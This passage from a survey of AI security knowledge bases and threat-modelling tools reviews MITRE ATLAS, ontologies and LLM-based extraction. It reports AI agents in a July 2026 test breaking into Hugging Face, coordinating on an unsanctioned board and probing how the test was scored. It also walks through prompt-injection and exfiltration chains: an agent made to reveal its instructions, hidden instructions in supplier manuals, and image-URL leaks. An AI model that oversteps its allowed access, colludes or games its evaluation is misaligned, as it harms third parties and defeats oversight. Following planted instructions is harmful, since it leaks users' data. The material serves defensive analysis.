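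Another of the four case studies shows how ATLAS handles attacks with several steps. According to PromptRiskDB's copy, a researcher gave commands to the agent, then called ClawdBot, through its control interface and got it to reveal its basic instructions. The researcher could then have read private conversations and sent messages in the user's name. The case study places these steps in order under Execution, Discovery, Exfiltration and Impact. ETSI's core relations cannot express this order.

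Ordered steps also let analysts compare attacks. Sundar (2026), announcing the report in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Suppose one attack begins with a web page and another with a malicious add-on, but both must change the agent's configuration to survive a restart. If the owner protects the configuration, both attacks fail at that step. With enough case studies, a program could search for such points by finding the techniques that appear on every recorded route to a given harm, though it would miss routes that nobody has recorded.

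The OpenClaw incident required new entries in ATLAS but apparently no new tactics, which are its top-level categories. ATLAS had 16 tactics in both November 2025 and August 2026. It also already covered some of the techniques, having listed indirect prompt injection since 2023 and added entries for poisoning an agent's context and changing its configuration the previous September. The work with Zenity had therefore cut the schema delay before the incident.

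Most of these attacks exploit permissions that the agent legitimately has. Mandiant's testers, for example, got a company's internal assistant to copy confidential code to an outside account on a company-approved website (Help Net Security). This attack closely matches "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", another of the September 2025 techniques.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had relaxed some of their usual refusals for the test. According to Elastic, a security vendor, the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved on to other machines. The reconstructed timeline lists about 17,600 actions between roughly 9 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief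 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Existing tactics are enough to describe the intrusion inside Hugging Face's network. Human intruders have stolen credentials and moved between machines for decades, and ATT&CK has long covered both. An editor could add the intrusion to ATLAS as a case study made up almost entirely of existing techniques.

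The attacker is much harder to classify. Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as covering adversaries who target AI systems, but in July an AI system carried out the attack, and no person seems to have wanted Hugging Face attacked. An editor could list Hugging Face as the target because it hosts AI models, but the entry would then direct readers to the wrong precautions. Although Hugging Face could fix the flaws in its software, only OpenAI could have kept its agents inside the test. Developers who run similar tests therefore have the most need to reassess their systems after such an incident.

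ETSI's ontology does better here, because an editor could enter OpenAI's agents as threat agents without changing any classes. The editor would still need to add a relation linking an agent to the person it acts for. In the OpenClaw attack, that person would be the stranger who wrote the web page. In the July attack, the editor would need to enter "nobody" explicitly, because a reasoner would treat a blank field as unknown.

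| | OpenClaw | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already covered | prompt injection, poisoned context, changed configuration | stolen credentials, movement between machines |
| Needed a new entry | seven techniques and four case studies | a case study |
| Needed a new category | none at the level of tactics | an AI attacker that no person directs, and cooperation among such agents |

The new category also needs a boundary. Help Net Security describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 calls to another service in under an hour, and ran up a bill of about $50,000. That agent had no attacker behind it either, but it was malfunctioning, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's machines to achieve an aim. A sensible rule might be to count a case as an attack when the system does something that would be an intrusion if a person did it, whatever anyone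 intended.

ATLAS has plenty of advice for potential victims, such as OpenClaw's users, who need to protect their agent from strangers. It has little for a developer that, like OpenAI, needs to stop its own agents from attacking others. NIST has since published a safety playbook for rogue AI agents, which Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises for the opposite gap, leaving the victims exposed.

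The July attack also shows that editors cannot fully record a complicated incident within a few days. Elastic reports that Hugging Face had to reconstruct the events with its own language models because the safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack data. METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. Before then, editors could have recorded the break-in but not how the agents had cooperated.

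### AI techniques in ATT&CK

MITRE has also begun to cover AI in ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques to the part that covers company networks. It also added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. ATT&CK can now classify attacks that use AI as a tool, as ATLAS does for attacks on AI. An AI system that attacks without anyone's direction still doesn't fit neatly into either.

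The need for such additions had been clear for some months. Anthropic compared the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 with ATT&CK's techniques, and concluded that ATT&CK did not fully capture what made attackers with AI dangerous. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques used to be a reasonable measure of an attacker's ability, but it no longer is when a model can carry out the difficult steps for a beginner. Anthropic learned more from where in an attack people used AI. Two-thirds of the accounts used it for preparatory work such as writing malware, and only 6.5% for moving through a network they had already entered.

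Adding more techniques won't solve this problem on its own. Anthropic was partly concerned that AI can link many steps with little human help, and a list of steps doesn't show whether a person or a program chose them. An editor could record how much of each attack was automated, perhaps as a field in each campaign, but investigators would often have to guess.

The additions to ATT&CK are also modest. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) shows that its company-network section had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in April, and 227 and 479 in October. The net increase is nine, and some of the nine may have nothing to do with AI. The two releases were six months apart, so an attack that just misses one may not be added for another six months, even though ATLAS now comes out monthly. The number of mitigations in that section stayed at 44, and a security team that looks up one of the new AI techniques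 will find no mitigation written specifically for it.

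## Getting new attacks from papers into a knowledge base, by hand and by language model

To add an attack to a catalogue such as ATLAS, an editor has to find the paper, judge whether the attack is sound and new, and extract what the attacker knew, what they targeted and what happened. The editor then matches these details to the knowledge base's classes, links the attack to the defences it affects, and checks the entry.

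A single paper can take an editor some time to process. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors covers ten defences, three levels of attacker knowledge and two sets of images, which allows up to 60 results, although they did not test every combination. An editor looking for attacks on image restoration might not open it, because the title mentions only detection. The KU Leuven team processed about 60 papers, and other teams have tried to cover much more of the literature.

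### From 28,469 papers to 55 poisoning attacks

Altoub, AlQurashi and colleagues (2022), in *An Ontological Knowledge Base of Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, built an OWL ontology of attacks on deep neural networks. They searched four academic databases for work from 2013 to mid-2021 and got 28,469 results, or 12,460 after removing duplicates. With help from screening software, they narrowed these to 712 papers. They chose 52 to read in full, about one in 240 of the distinct papers, and found 55 attacks.

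The ontology describes each attack using six main classes, which have 36 subclasses between them:

| Class | What it records | Some of the options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security violations | what the attack damages | confidentiality, integrity, availability, privacy |
| Attackers' knowledge | what the attacker knows about the model | everything, something, nothing |
| Access impacts | what the attacker can do with his access | corrupt the learning algorithm, alter data, add data, exploit a pre-trained model |
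| Model architectures | the type of network | convolutional, recurrent, federated |
| Triggers | the pattern that sets off a backdoor | none, one or several, visible or invisible |
| Attack vectors | the general method | poisoning without a trigger, backdoor, Trojan |

An analyst could use these classes to find, say, backdoors with invisible triggers that need no knowledge of the model. But none of the six covers defences, and Altoub's team excluded papers that did not propose an attack, so the analyst could not learn from them which defences have failed.

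Combining these entries with another knowledge base would take care. Altoub and colleagues associate integrity violations with false positives and availability violations with false negatives. That suits a face-recognition login, where a false positive lets an impostor in. But in a spam filter, a positive normally means spam, so a spam message that gets through is a false negative. Biggio and Roli call this an integrity violation. A program that merged the two sources using these definitions could misfile attacks without producing a contradiction.

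*An Ontological Knowledge Base of Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* appeared as a preprint in August 2022, about a year after the search ended. By then, even the newest attacks in it were about a year old, and the oldest, from 2017, were about five. The team also accepted only papers from journals and conference proceedings, so an attack first described in a preprint didn't qualify until it was formally published.

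### A catalogue with 105 tools

*Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge* (Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli, 2022) covers evasion and the theft of models and data as well as poisoning. Its framework, AI/ML ATT&CK, is named after MITRE's catalogue but comes from the Rochester Institute of Technology. The framework contains 102 attacks, 65 mitigations and 105 tools.

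The team searched IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library for papers from 2000 to 2021. They cut 20,321 results to 3,329 by title and then to 860 by abstract. They drafted the categories after reading a random tenth of those, and revised them as they read the rest. This method bases the categories on the literature, but every late revision means going back to papers already entered.

Each attack entry records the attacker's knowledge, method and target, and the kind of harm. Users can also find suitable techniques by following decision trees that cover 26 attack scenarios and 25 defence scenarios. The list of tools is probably the most practical part, because an engineer who finds a relevant attack may also find a program that carries it out, which could shorten the assessment delay considerably.

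However, neither library includes papers from ICLR, the conference whose 2018 defences Athalye's team broke. Fazelnia's team could find ICLR papers only by following references in papers they already had. The attributes for mitigations cover the target, approach and timing, but there is no field for an attack that has since broken the mitigation.

*Attacks, Defenses, and Tools* (Fazelnia, Khokhlov and Mirakhorli, 2022) presented an earlier version of the framework at a different web address, based on about 14,500 search results up to 2020. At least one update followed, extending the framework's coverage by a year. It is unclear whether anyone has updated it or the poisoning ontology since. Both literature searches ended before prompt injection was named in 2022.

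### What happens after publication

The volume of papers alone does not explain why updates stop. At two hours per paper, the 260 or so papers that appear each month would occupy three or four editors full-time. An organisation like MITRE could afford that, but academics probably get more credit for a new ontology than for the fifth revision of an old one.

Computer security already has plenty of new ontologies. *Rethinking Cybersecurity Ontology Classification and Evaluation* (Leblanc, Robin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87, most of them unrelated to machine learning. Only one, CRATELO, met all three of the review's criteria: a careful general description of its field, a form that software could use, and basic concepts taken from a foundational ontology, which defines general notions such as "agent" and "event". CRATELO's code dates from 2014 and appears to be lost.

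Leblanc and colleagues blame the low rate of reuse partly on a lack of trust. They propose four signs of credibility: a recognised standard refers to the ontology, a good journal or conference has published it, experienced practitioners have reviewed it, and organisations use it. Practitioner review would be an improvement, because a 2020 review of 50 security ontologies, cited by Lourenço and colleagues, found that few had been explicitly validated and that most developers relied on informal reviews.

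An older definition of credibility also counted an ontology's history, including how often people revised it. Leblanc and colleagues left this out of their four signs because version records are often incomplete, and they acknowledge that they captured stability and change only partly. The omission is serious for a knowledge base of attacks, because an ontology could have all four signs and contain nothing newer than 2021.

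WAVED is an ontology that combines ATT&CK, D3FEND and other MITRE catalogues. Leblanc and colleagues consider it highly credible, partly because security teams trust those catalogues. But those teams trust the versions that MITRE maintains, and a copy loses its value unless somebody updates it. Before adopting an ontology, a security team should ask for the date of the newest paper in it and how many old entries its editors corrected in the past year.

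### Five agents and a sample of 300

Language models could take over much of the reading needed to find new attacks. Two related studies allow a comparison. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, searched research papers and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures and misuse, for attacks missing from ATLAS. They also checked software repositories for known flaws. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, extended the project with five agents running on GPT-4o.

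| | Tidjon and Khomh | Foundjem and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks from ATLAS | 15 | 26 |
| Attacks from the AI Incident Database | 60 | 12 |
| Attacks from the literature | 13 | 55 |
| Stated total | 89 | 93 |
| Software repositories | 854 | 854 |

The 2022 figures for attacks add up to 88, not the reported 89. The 2025 paper lists 854 repositories, but its breakdown of 845 from GitHub and 11 from a Python database adds up to 856. Elsewhere it reports keeping 834 from GitHub, which with the other 11 would make 845. The 854 may be left over from 2022. These errors hardly affect the conclusions, but a program that extracted the totals would copy the errors too.

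Foundjem's agents started with 14 well-known papers and a short query, which GPT-4o expanded. Searches of three academic databases returned 4,820 articles, and the team drew a random sample of 300. The software then picked out the passages most relevant to the query, re-ranked them, and gave the best 50 to GPT-4o as evidence. GPT-4o extracted attack methods, weaknesses and the stage of development at which each attack occurs. Other parts of the system linked the results to ATLAS, searched code repositories and drew the graph.

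A random sample of 300 is large enough to estimate, say, what share of papers discuss poisoning. It is a poor way to find new attacks, because few papers describe a new attack at first. If k of the 4,820 articles describe an attack, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is about

1 − (1 − 300/4820)ᵏ.

The chance that the sample includes a paper describing a given attack is 6% if the attack appears in one paper, 47% if it appears in ten, and 96% if it appears in fifty. The method therefore mostly finds attacks that are already well known. Sampling also gave up one of the main advantages of using software, which can read thousands of papers.

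The search had a similar bias, because a paper qualified only if it mentioned at least one familiar kind of threat, such as data poisoning, a backdoor or an adversarial example. A paper about a quite different kind of threat might never have reached the agents.

Foundjem and colleagues report finding several threats that ATLAS lacked, but they compared their results with a version containing 52 techniques and 39 sub-techniques. By November 2025, the month before their paper, ATLAS had 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques, so MITRE may already have added some of the missing threats.

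### How far the 2025 results were checked

Foundjem's team tested part of the system on 200 publicly listed software flaws. A small language model assigned each flaw to one of eight classes of threat. When its confidence was below 60%, GPT-4o reconsidered the answer. The team scored the results with F1, which combines precision P, the share of the system's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the right answers that it finds:

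F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-4o rechecked 73 flaws and changed the class of 43, and average F1 across the classes rose from 0.71 to 0.87. That is a useful gain, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the team also used these 200 flaws to choose the 60% threshold. If so, the 0.87 is probably a little too high.

In a separate check, two security professionals reviewed the labels for where each vulnerability arises and what it affects. They agreed almost completely, with a Cohen's κ of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Neither check measured how often the agents misread a research paper.

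One of the team's own examples appears to contain an invented reference. MLflow, a program for managing models, had a flaw that let two models share effectively the same name. GPT-4o sensibly changed the flaw's class from model theft to poisoning of the model store, but its recorded reasoning cites "IMP-T1645" as an existing ATLAS class. ATLAS codes begin with AML, as in AML.T0051 for prompt injection, so a simple lookup would have caught the apparent error.

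The system also has to put every flaw into one of the eight classes, so it would give a new kind of threat the nearest existing label. The editors could instead treat the system's low confidence in a label as a sign that they need a new class, which would help reduce the schema delay.

### Turning Siemens's rules into OWL

In *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (2026), Goyal, Kamath and Sunder gave a language model the easier task of translating existing rules into OWL. Siemens assesses AI projects with a questionnaire of 33 yes-or-no attributes and about 63 rules that determine which hazards apply. Experts normally work through the rules by hand, but once Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated them, the reasoner HermiT could apply them.

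One rule flags a risk of hallucination, or made-up output, for any system that has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video. In simplified Manchester syntax, it becomes:

AISystem and (hasModel some AIModel) and (producesOutput some (Text or Audio or Image or Video)) SubClassOf (hasRelevantHazard value Hallucination)

If the ontology describes an HR chatbot with a model and text output, HermiT infers that hallucination is a relevant hazard.

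Claude needed three attempts to find a workable design. HermiT rejected the first as inconsistent. The second was consistent, but it classified the chatbot as a kind of hallucination hazard instead of a system that has one. The third gave the right answer. Goyal and colleagues sorted the errors they met into five types:

| Error | How the team found it |
| --- | --- |
| One name for both a class and an individual | HermiT |
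| A wrong address for an imported ontology | a failed import in an ontology editor |
| A system classified as a kind of hazard | HermiT, with a test system |
| An output labelled too generally, as "Modality" instead of "Text" | a rule that should have applied did not |
| Rules and project data in the same file | problems when loading it into a database |

Every OWL rule needed at least one correction, but the team built its first prototype in hours instead of the weeks it would have expected. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a reasoner is essential for this work. That seems right, but HermiT alone exposed only one of the five types of error. In the "Modality" case, it correctly drew no conclusion from a wrong description, so a person had to know that a conclusion was missing.

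The finished set had 50 rules. HermiT found 42 relevant hazards for the invented HR chatbot and 11 for a real voice assistant. On the 15 rules the team reports in detail, the results matched the experts' judgement exactly. But eight of the 50 rules did not fire because their conditions were absent, and a rule with a mistake in its conditions would not have fired either. To test those eight, the team would need further systems that ought to trigger them.

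Siemens had also supplied clear rules, whereas a research paper may describe the attacker's access only in an appendix. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would extract attacks from papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes on either task.

### The same output, scored from 0.16 to 0.70

More recent evaluations use reports about ordinary hackers and malware. Even there, published accuracy figures are hard to compare. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, Hakim and Song (2026) examined twelve systems and benchmarks for turning such reports into triples, and could reconstruct the scoring rule for only five.

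Suppose a human annotator writes "APT29 *deployed* Cobalt Strike Beacon", where APT29 is a group of hackers and Cobalt Strike is a hacking tool, and a system produces "APT29 *uses* Cobalt Strike". A strict scoring rule marks this wrong, while a lenient one accepts it. Hakim and Song scored one fixed set of answers under different rules, and its F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.70. They also compared ten systems under eight rules. Of the 45 pairs of systems, 11 changed order depending on the rule, so a team choosing the better-scoring system could pick the wrong one.

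Some scoring rules even count a triple as correct when its subject and object are swapped. That may be harmless for "is related to", but it could be a serious error for attacks and defences, because "the filter *defeats* the attack" and "the attack *defeats* the filter" lead to opposite advice.

Hakim and Song compared the automatic scoring rules with human judgements on 378 items, and none agreed with the reviewers more than 71% of the time. They report that the language-model judge in *GRID* (2026), a benchmark of 249 security articles, agreed with human reviewers 86% of the time. That is good enough for comparing systems, but the judge still disagreed with reviewers about one time in seven.

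Relative scores need similar caution because they do not show how often a model was right. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that open models running on local computers achieved 99.2% of the best commercial model's performance on entities and 97.8% on relations. This is encouraging for firms that cannot send confidential reports to an outside company.

Automatic checks can also throw away good answers. Hakim and Song built a system with fixed rules for rejecting or repairing suspicious triples, and tested it in seven set-ups. The rules reduced precision for every model run offline, but for none hosted by an outside company. They had written the rules while looking at a strong model's output. Other models labelled entities more loosely, and the rules sometimes rejected triples that were essentially correct. An editor who switches models therefore has to test the checks again. *TACTIC-KG* (2026) instead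 uses a separate AI agent as a verifier. Such a verifier might handle loose labels better, but its verdict alone doesn't show which rule a triple broke.

Papers on machine-learning attacks are probably harder to process than threat reports. A report often states plainly which group used which tool, while a paper may describe tests of one attack against several defences, with different results for each kind of attacker.

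### Consistent but false

A reasoner can catch some extraction errors. Suppose a language model processes Carlini and Wagner's paper and outputs "AverageFilter *breaks* BlurAwareAttack", with the attack and defence reversed. If the ontology states that only attacks can break things and that nothing is both an attack and a defence, the reasoner HermiT will report a contradiction. Without the second statement, it will infer that the filter is an attack.

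Now suppose the model produces "BlurAwareAttack *requires* NoAccess", when the experiment gave the attacker full access. Nothing in the ontology contradicts this, so HermiT would accept it, and every firm that uses the filter might get a warning about outsiders. Only somebody who checked the paper would notice the mistake.

Turning a paper's claims into triples can also hide how uncertain they were. Foundjem and colleagues discuss Tek Fog, an app reportedly used to spread political propaganda in India. They say it may use a language model such as GPT-2, but then list the use of a pre-trained model among the techniques they observed. Once that technique is recorded as a triple, users cannot tell that it was a guess.

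Hakim and Song's system stores the source passage with each triple, which makes such errors much quicker to find. However, the passage shows only that the source made the claim, not that the claim is true. A model that extracted every claim correctly from the original papers would have recorded all 44 defences in the four Carlini studies as successful, and a reviewer would have found supporting text even for those that later failed.

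Attackers might also plant false information in papers. A paper could contain hidden text telling a language model to record a weak defence as sound, just as a CV could contain hidden instructions for the model that reads it. An attacker could also invent an experiment, which might fool human editors too. This risk is an inference from attacks on other systems that read untrusted text, but it is a good reason not to let the model that reads papers change the knowledge base directly.

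### Faster reading and the work of review

Software that checked for new papers every day could produce draft entries within a day or two, instead of months. Foundjem's project did not achieve this because it worked from a snapshot. Its ATLAS and incident data ended in 2024 and the paper appeared in December 2025, a gap about as long as that of the handmade poisoning ontology. To shorten the recording delay, somebody has to keep the software running and publish its results continuously.

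Editors would then spend less time reading and more time reviewing. If each of 260 papers a month produced ten triples, and 90% were right, the knowledge base would gain 260 false statements a month. Checking all 2,600 triples at two minutes each would take about 87 hours, while reading every paper at two hours each would take 520. But a reviewer who sees only the extracted triples will not notice what the model left out, such as a condition on the attacker's access, so editors would still need to read a sample of papers in full.

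It would also make sense for them to publish new attacks at once, marked "unreviewed", and to hold back claims of successful defence until a person has read the paper. A false report that an attack breaks a defence usually just leads firms to make an unnecessary check, but they may be left exposed if a defence is wrongly reported to work.

Automation may help most when the categories change. The annotators for *GRID* gradually found that security articles needed refinements that STIX lacked, and Fazelnia's team had to revise its categories while reading. Few people would reread 860 papers to fill in one new field, such as the number of attempts an attacker needed. A language model could do that quickly, and *ANCHOR* already accepts a different ontology without reconfiguration. Somebody would still have to notice the missing field, but adding it would no longer require restarting the survey.

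## Tools that turn a system description into a list of threats

Once an attack is in a knowledge base, system owners still have to find out whether it applies to their own systems. Automated threat modelling does part of that work. An engineer describes the system, and software matches the system's parts to known threats, ranks the matches and proposes defences.

The description is usually a data flow diagram. It shows the people and outside systems involved, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and the flows between them. Many diagrams also mark trust boundaries between parts with different privileges. For the office spam filter, one flow would run from outside senders across a trust boundary to the filter. Another would run from the store of marked mail to the program that retrains the filter.

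Many tools match threats to the diagram using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). STRIDE links each kind of element in the diagram to its typical threats. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) gives the example of data stores, which STRIDE links to information disclosure. An analyst would check whether an outsider could read the office's stored mail. The dictionary attack counts as tampering, but an analyst who had never heard of it might not think of it from the word "tampering" alone.

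### Four ways of matching threats to a system

De Rosa, Maunero and colleagues (2022), in *ThreMA*, built a tool for ordinary IT infrastructure in OWL. An architect enters the hardware, software, networks and data flows. A reasoner called Pellet then applies rules written in SWRL, a language that adds if-then rules to OWL. In simplified form, one of them is:

Asset(a) and isProtectedBy(a, m) and AuthenticationMethod(m) → a is threatened by flaws in authentication

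The threats come from CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, which De Rosa and colleagues sorted into twelve categories. Adding a login makes ThreMA's list of threats longer, because De Rosa and colleagues reason that attackers often get in through badly configured defences. For the same reason, recording a defence never removes a threat. They chose this deliberately, but it also suits OWL, in which new facts never cancel old conclusions.

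ThreMA was tried on infrastructure from Italian public bodies. In one model with about 100 components, the reasoner found more than 1,000 threats. Nobody compared the list with one drawn up by experts, so it is unclear how many of those threats mattered or what was missing. ThreMA also has no classes for training data or trained models, so it would treat the spam filter like any other program.

STRIDE-AI is a method for analysts that starts from the assets a machine-learning project produces and uses, such as labelled data and trained models. It borrows failure mode and effects analysis from engineering, so the analyst asks what each asset is supposed to do, how it could fail, and what would happen then. The analyst then matches each failure to a security property, such as integrity, and each property to a STRIDE threat.

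Its developers applied the method to software that predicts faults at solar power plants. Devices at the plants sign their sensor readings, so false ones are hard to insert. However, the energy company adds the labels later, and the signatures do not cover them. An attacker with access at that point could poison the training data by switching the labels, without changing any readings. A simple rule that signed data is safe from tampering would have missed this attack.

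Finding such cases takes an analyst's judgement, and *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) points out that this manual work makes STRIDE-AI hard to scale. The paper's tool, ThreatFinderAI, automates matching assets to threats. The engineer draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets, and the software looks up each asset in threat catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS.

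To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts in security and data science first listed 44 threats to a healthcare platform that trains models on clinical data. Seven people with no security background then used the tool to model the same platform. In the experts' judgement, four of the seven found every relevant threat. Two of those four were data scientists and one was a pharmacist with little knowledge of AI. Usability scores ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged 62.

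The pharmacist's result is encouraging, but the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have found all 44, along with 52 that the experts had not listed. Von der Assen and colleagues do not report how many irrelevant threats the participants kept. The test also could not reveal a threat missing from both the catalogue and the experts' list.

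Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, put more effort into ranking. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about one particular attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Each answer about access becomes a score between 0 and 1, and the feasibility of attack a is the product of the scores for everything the attack needs:

F(a) = Score(f₁) × Score(f₂) × …

If an attack needs access to the training data, scored at 0.2, and detailed feedback from the model, scored at 0.5, its feasibility is 0.1. FRAME rescales this number and multiplies it by the attack's success rate in published experiments on similar systems. It does so separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as a sticker on a road sign. The two likelihoods, L_d and L_p, then combine with the impact I into a risk score out of 10:

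S(a) = 10 × I(a) × [1 − (1 − L_d)(1 − L_p)].

With L_d = 0.6, L_p = 0.1 and I = 0.9, the score is 10 × 0.9 × 0.64, or about 5.8. The impact, I, comes from the owner's answers about how much each kind of harm would matter. Shapira and colleagues print the formula for impact as the product of (1 − severity) over all the harms, which would give the worst attacks the lowest impact. They presumably meant 1 minus that product, because they describe impact as rising with severity.

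FRAME was tested on six real systems, including one that scores customers' product reviews. For an attacker who posts fake reviews, the highest-ranked threat was to submit many versions and see which ones the site displayed near the top. This threat scored 5.98. The most serious attack on availability, using reviews designed to slow the system down, scored 2.85. Three experts gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across the six systems, and the systems' developers agreed with its rankings.

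These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. FRAME calculated the ranking from the developers' own answers, so it was likely to match their priorities. The experts judged the ranking without first writing their own. Both groups could easily have missed a threat that FRAME left out.

The four designs also differ in what they give the engineer at the end:

| Design | How it ranks threats | What it offers on defences |
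| --- | --- | --- |
| ThreMA | no ranking | countermeasures from CAPEC |
| STRIDE-AI | the analyst scores each threat on five factors, including damage and ease of attack | left to the analyst |
| ThreatFinderAI | filters by asset and security goal, with estimates of financial loss | measures from its threat catalogues |
| FRAME | a score from 0 to 10 | out of scope, apart from one demonstration |

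### When a language model writes the list

A language model can read a diagram and write a list of threats without anyone first defining classes or rules. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The tool first turns the diagram into a detailed description of the system, then uses that description to generate threats. Its instructions to the model include knowledge from the bank's security staff. The tool takes minutes to do what can take weeks or months by hand.

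Eight experts at the bank each evaluated Auspex's output for a system they had already modelled by hand. Using GPT-4 Turbo, Auspex produced 246 threats, about 31 per system. The experts rejected 85, a little over a third, as false positives. They rated 142 as realistic but also marked 16 of these as false positives, so some experts may have understood the questions differently.

An expert could check 31 threats in an afternoon, so the false positives would not matter much if the list were complete. But the experiment did not measure what Auspex missed. Crossman and colleagues had the experts' own threat models, but the experts' methods varied too much for these to be used as a standard for checking Auspex's list.

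ASTRIDE (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) is designed for AI agents. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks such as prompt injection and the unsafe use of tools. Three models that can read images each analyse a diagram of the system, and a fourth model combines their answers. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 artificial examples. In one case, a model found only prompt injection before this training, but afterwards it also found that an attacker could corrupt the agent's context and misuse its tools.

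That improvement was for a single diagram. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of their examples for testing, but they give no count of threats found, missed or invented. They also noticed signs of overfitting, so the models may have learned details of the training examples that do not carry over to other diagrams. They therefore offer little evidence for their claim that ASTRIDE is accurate.

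Other evaluations set an easier task, in which models classify threats that somebody has already found. A model that does this correctly might still overlook the same threats in a diagram. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five language models assign six named threats to STRIDE categories. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, ran a larger test of this kind on threats to 5G networks, with eight models in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling.

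Grounding, which means giving the model a knowledge base to consult, should help it find more threats and invent fewer, but none of the three projects discussed here has shown how much it helps. Auspex's evaluation did not use grounding. ThreMoLIA, a tool for applications with built-in language models, retrieves entries from threat frameworks. Its developers warn in *ThreMoLIA* (2025) that ordinary security practices are likely to overlook threats specific to such models. An earlier tool, which Crossman and colleagues review, consulted the US National Vulnerability Database. Its developers tried it on 12 system descriptions but presented no formal results.

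A fair experiment would run the same model with and without the knowledge base, on the same diagrams of systems whose flaws are already known. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes using deliberately vulnerable applications, which would suit this experiment. Researchers could then count missed threats without relying on an expert's list, at least for the planted flaws.

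### A support chatbot that learns to send e-mail

Suppose that a firm runs a chatbot to answer customers' questions. For each question, it retrieves passages from a store of company documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Employees wrote most of the documents, but suppliers provided some of the product manuals. The store also holds internal price lists. A good tool would list at least these threats:

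| Threat | Why it applies |
| --- | --- |
| A customer's message overrides the firm's instructions | the model reads text from customers |
| A supplier hides an instruction in a manual | the model reads text from suppliers |
| A false passage in a manual leads to wrong answers | the model relies on the manuals |
| A customer gets the chatbot to reveal a price list | the model can retrieve internal documents |
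| Somebody sends so many questions that the service slows down | anyone can use the chatbot |

The firm then gives the chatbot a tool that sends e-mail, so it can forward difficult questions to staff and send instructions to customers. The diagram now includes the mail program, with one arrow from the model to the mail program and another from the mail program to outside addresses.

Three rules are enough to derive the most serious new threat:

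1. If a language model reads text that person P can write, P may be able to instruct the model.
2. If P can instruct a model that controls a tool, P may be able to use the tool.
3. If P can use a tool that sends data out, and the model can read document D, P may be able to obtain D.

Rule 1 already applied to the supplier who wrote a manual. Before the change, he could spoil the chatbot's answers, but he had no obvious way to receive anything because the answers went only to customers. With the new tool, he may be able to send e-mail, by rule 2, and to send himself the price lists, by rule 3. A reasoner could find this threat even if nobody had ever recorded an attack that used a manual and a mail program. By rule 2, a customer might also be able to send fraudulent messages from the firm's address.

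All of this depends on rule 1, which encodes prompt injection. Without it, a tool would treat the mail program as ordinary software at the end of a flow. ThreMA's rules, for instance, would list weak authentication and abuse of privileges if the architect had marked a trust boundary there. Those threats are real, but they would not lead the firm to the supplier's manual. A knowledge base completed in 2021 could therefore produce a long list of threats to this chatbot and still omit the most serious one.

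Some threats need their own entry. Suppose the chat page displays images from any web address that appears in an answer. A hidden instruction could make the model write an image address containing the customer's order number. The customer's browser would send the number to the attacker's server when it fetched the image. This attack was possible before the firm added e-mail, and the diagram has no arrow for it. A tool would find it only if somebody had recorded that displaying an answer can also send data out.

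Of these tools, ASTRIDE fits the example best because it covers both prompt injection and unsafe tool use. But it assigns each threat to a component, so it might flag the model and the mail program separately without connecting the supplier to the price lists. To be useful for agents, a tool has to trace paths through the diagram as well as check each component.

### Incomplete diagrams and long lists

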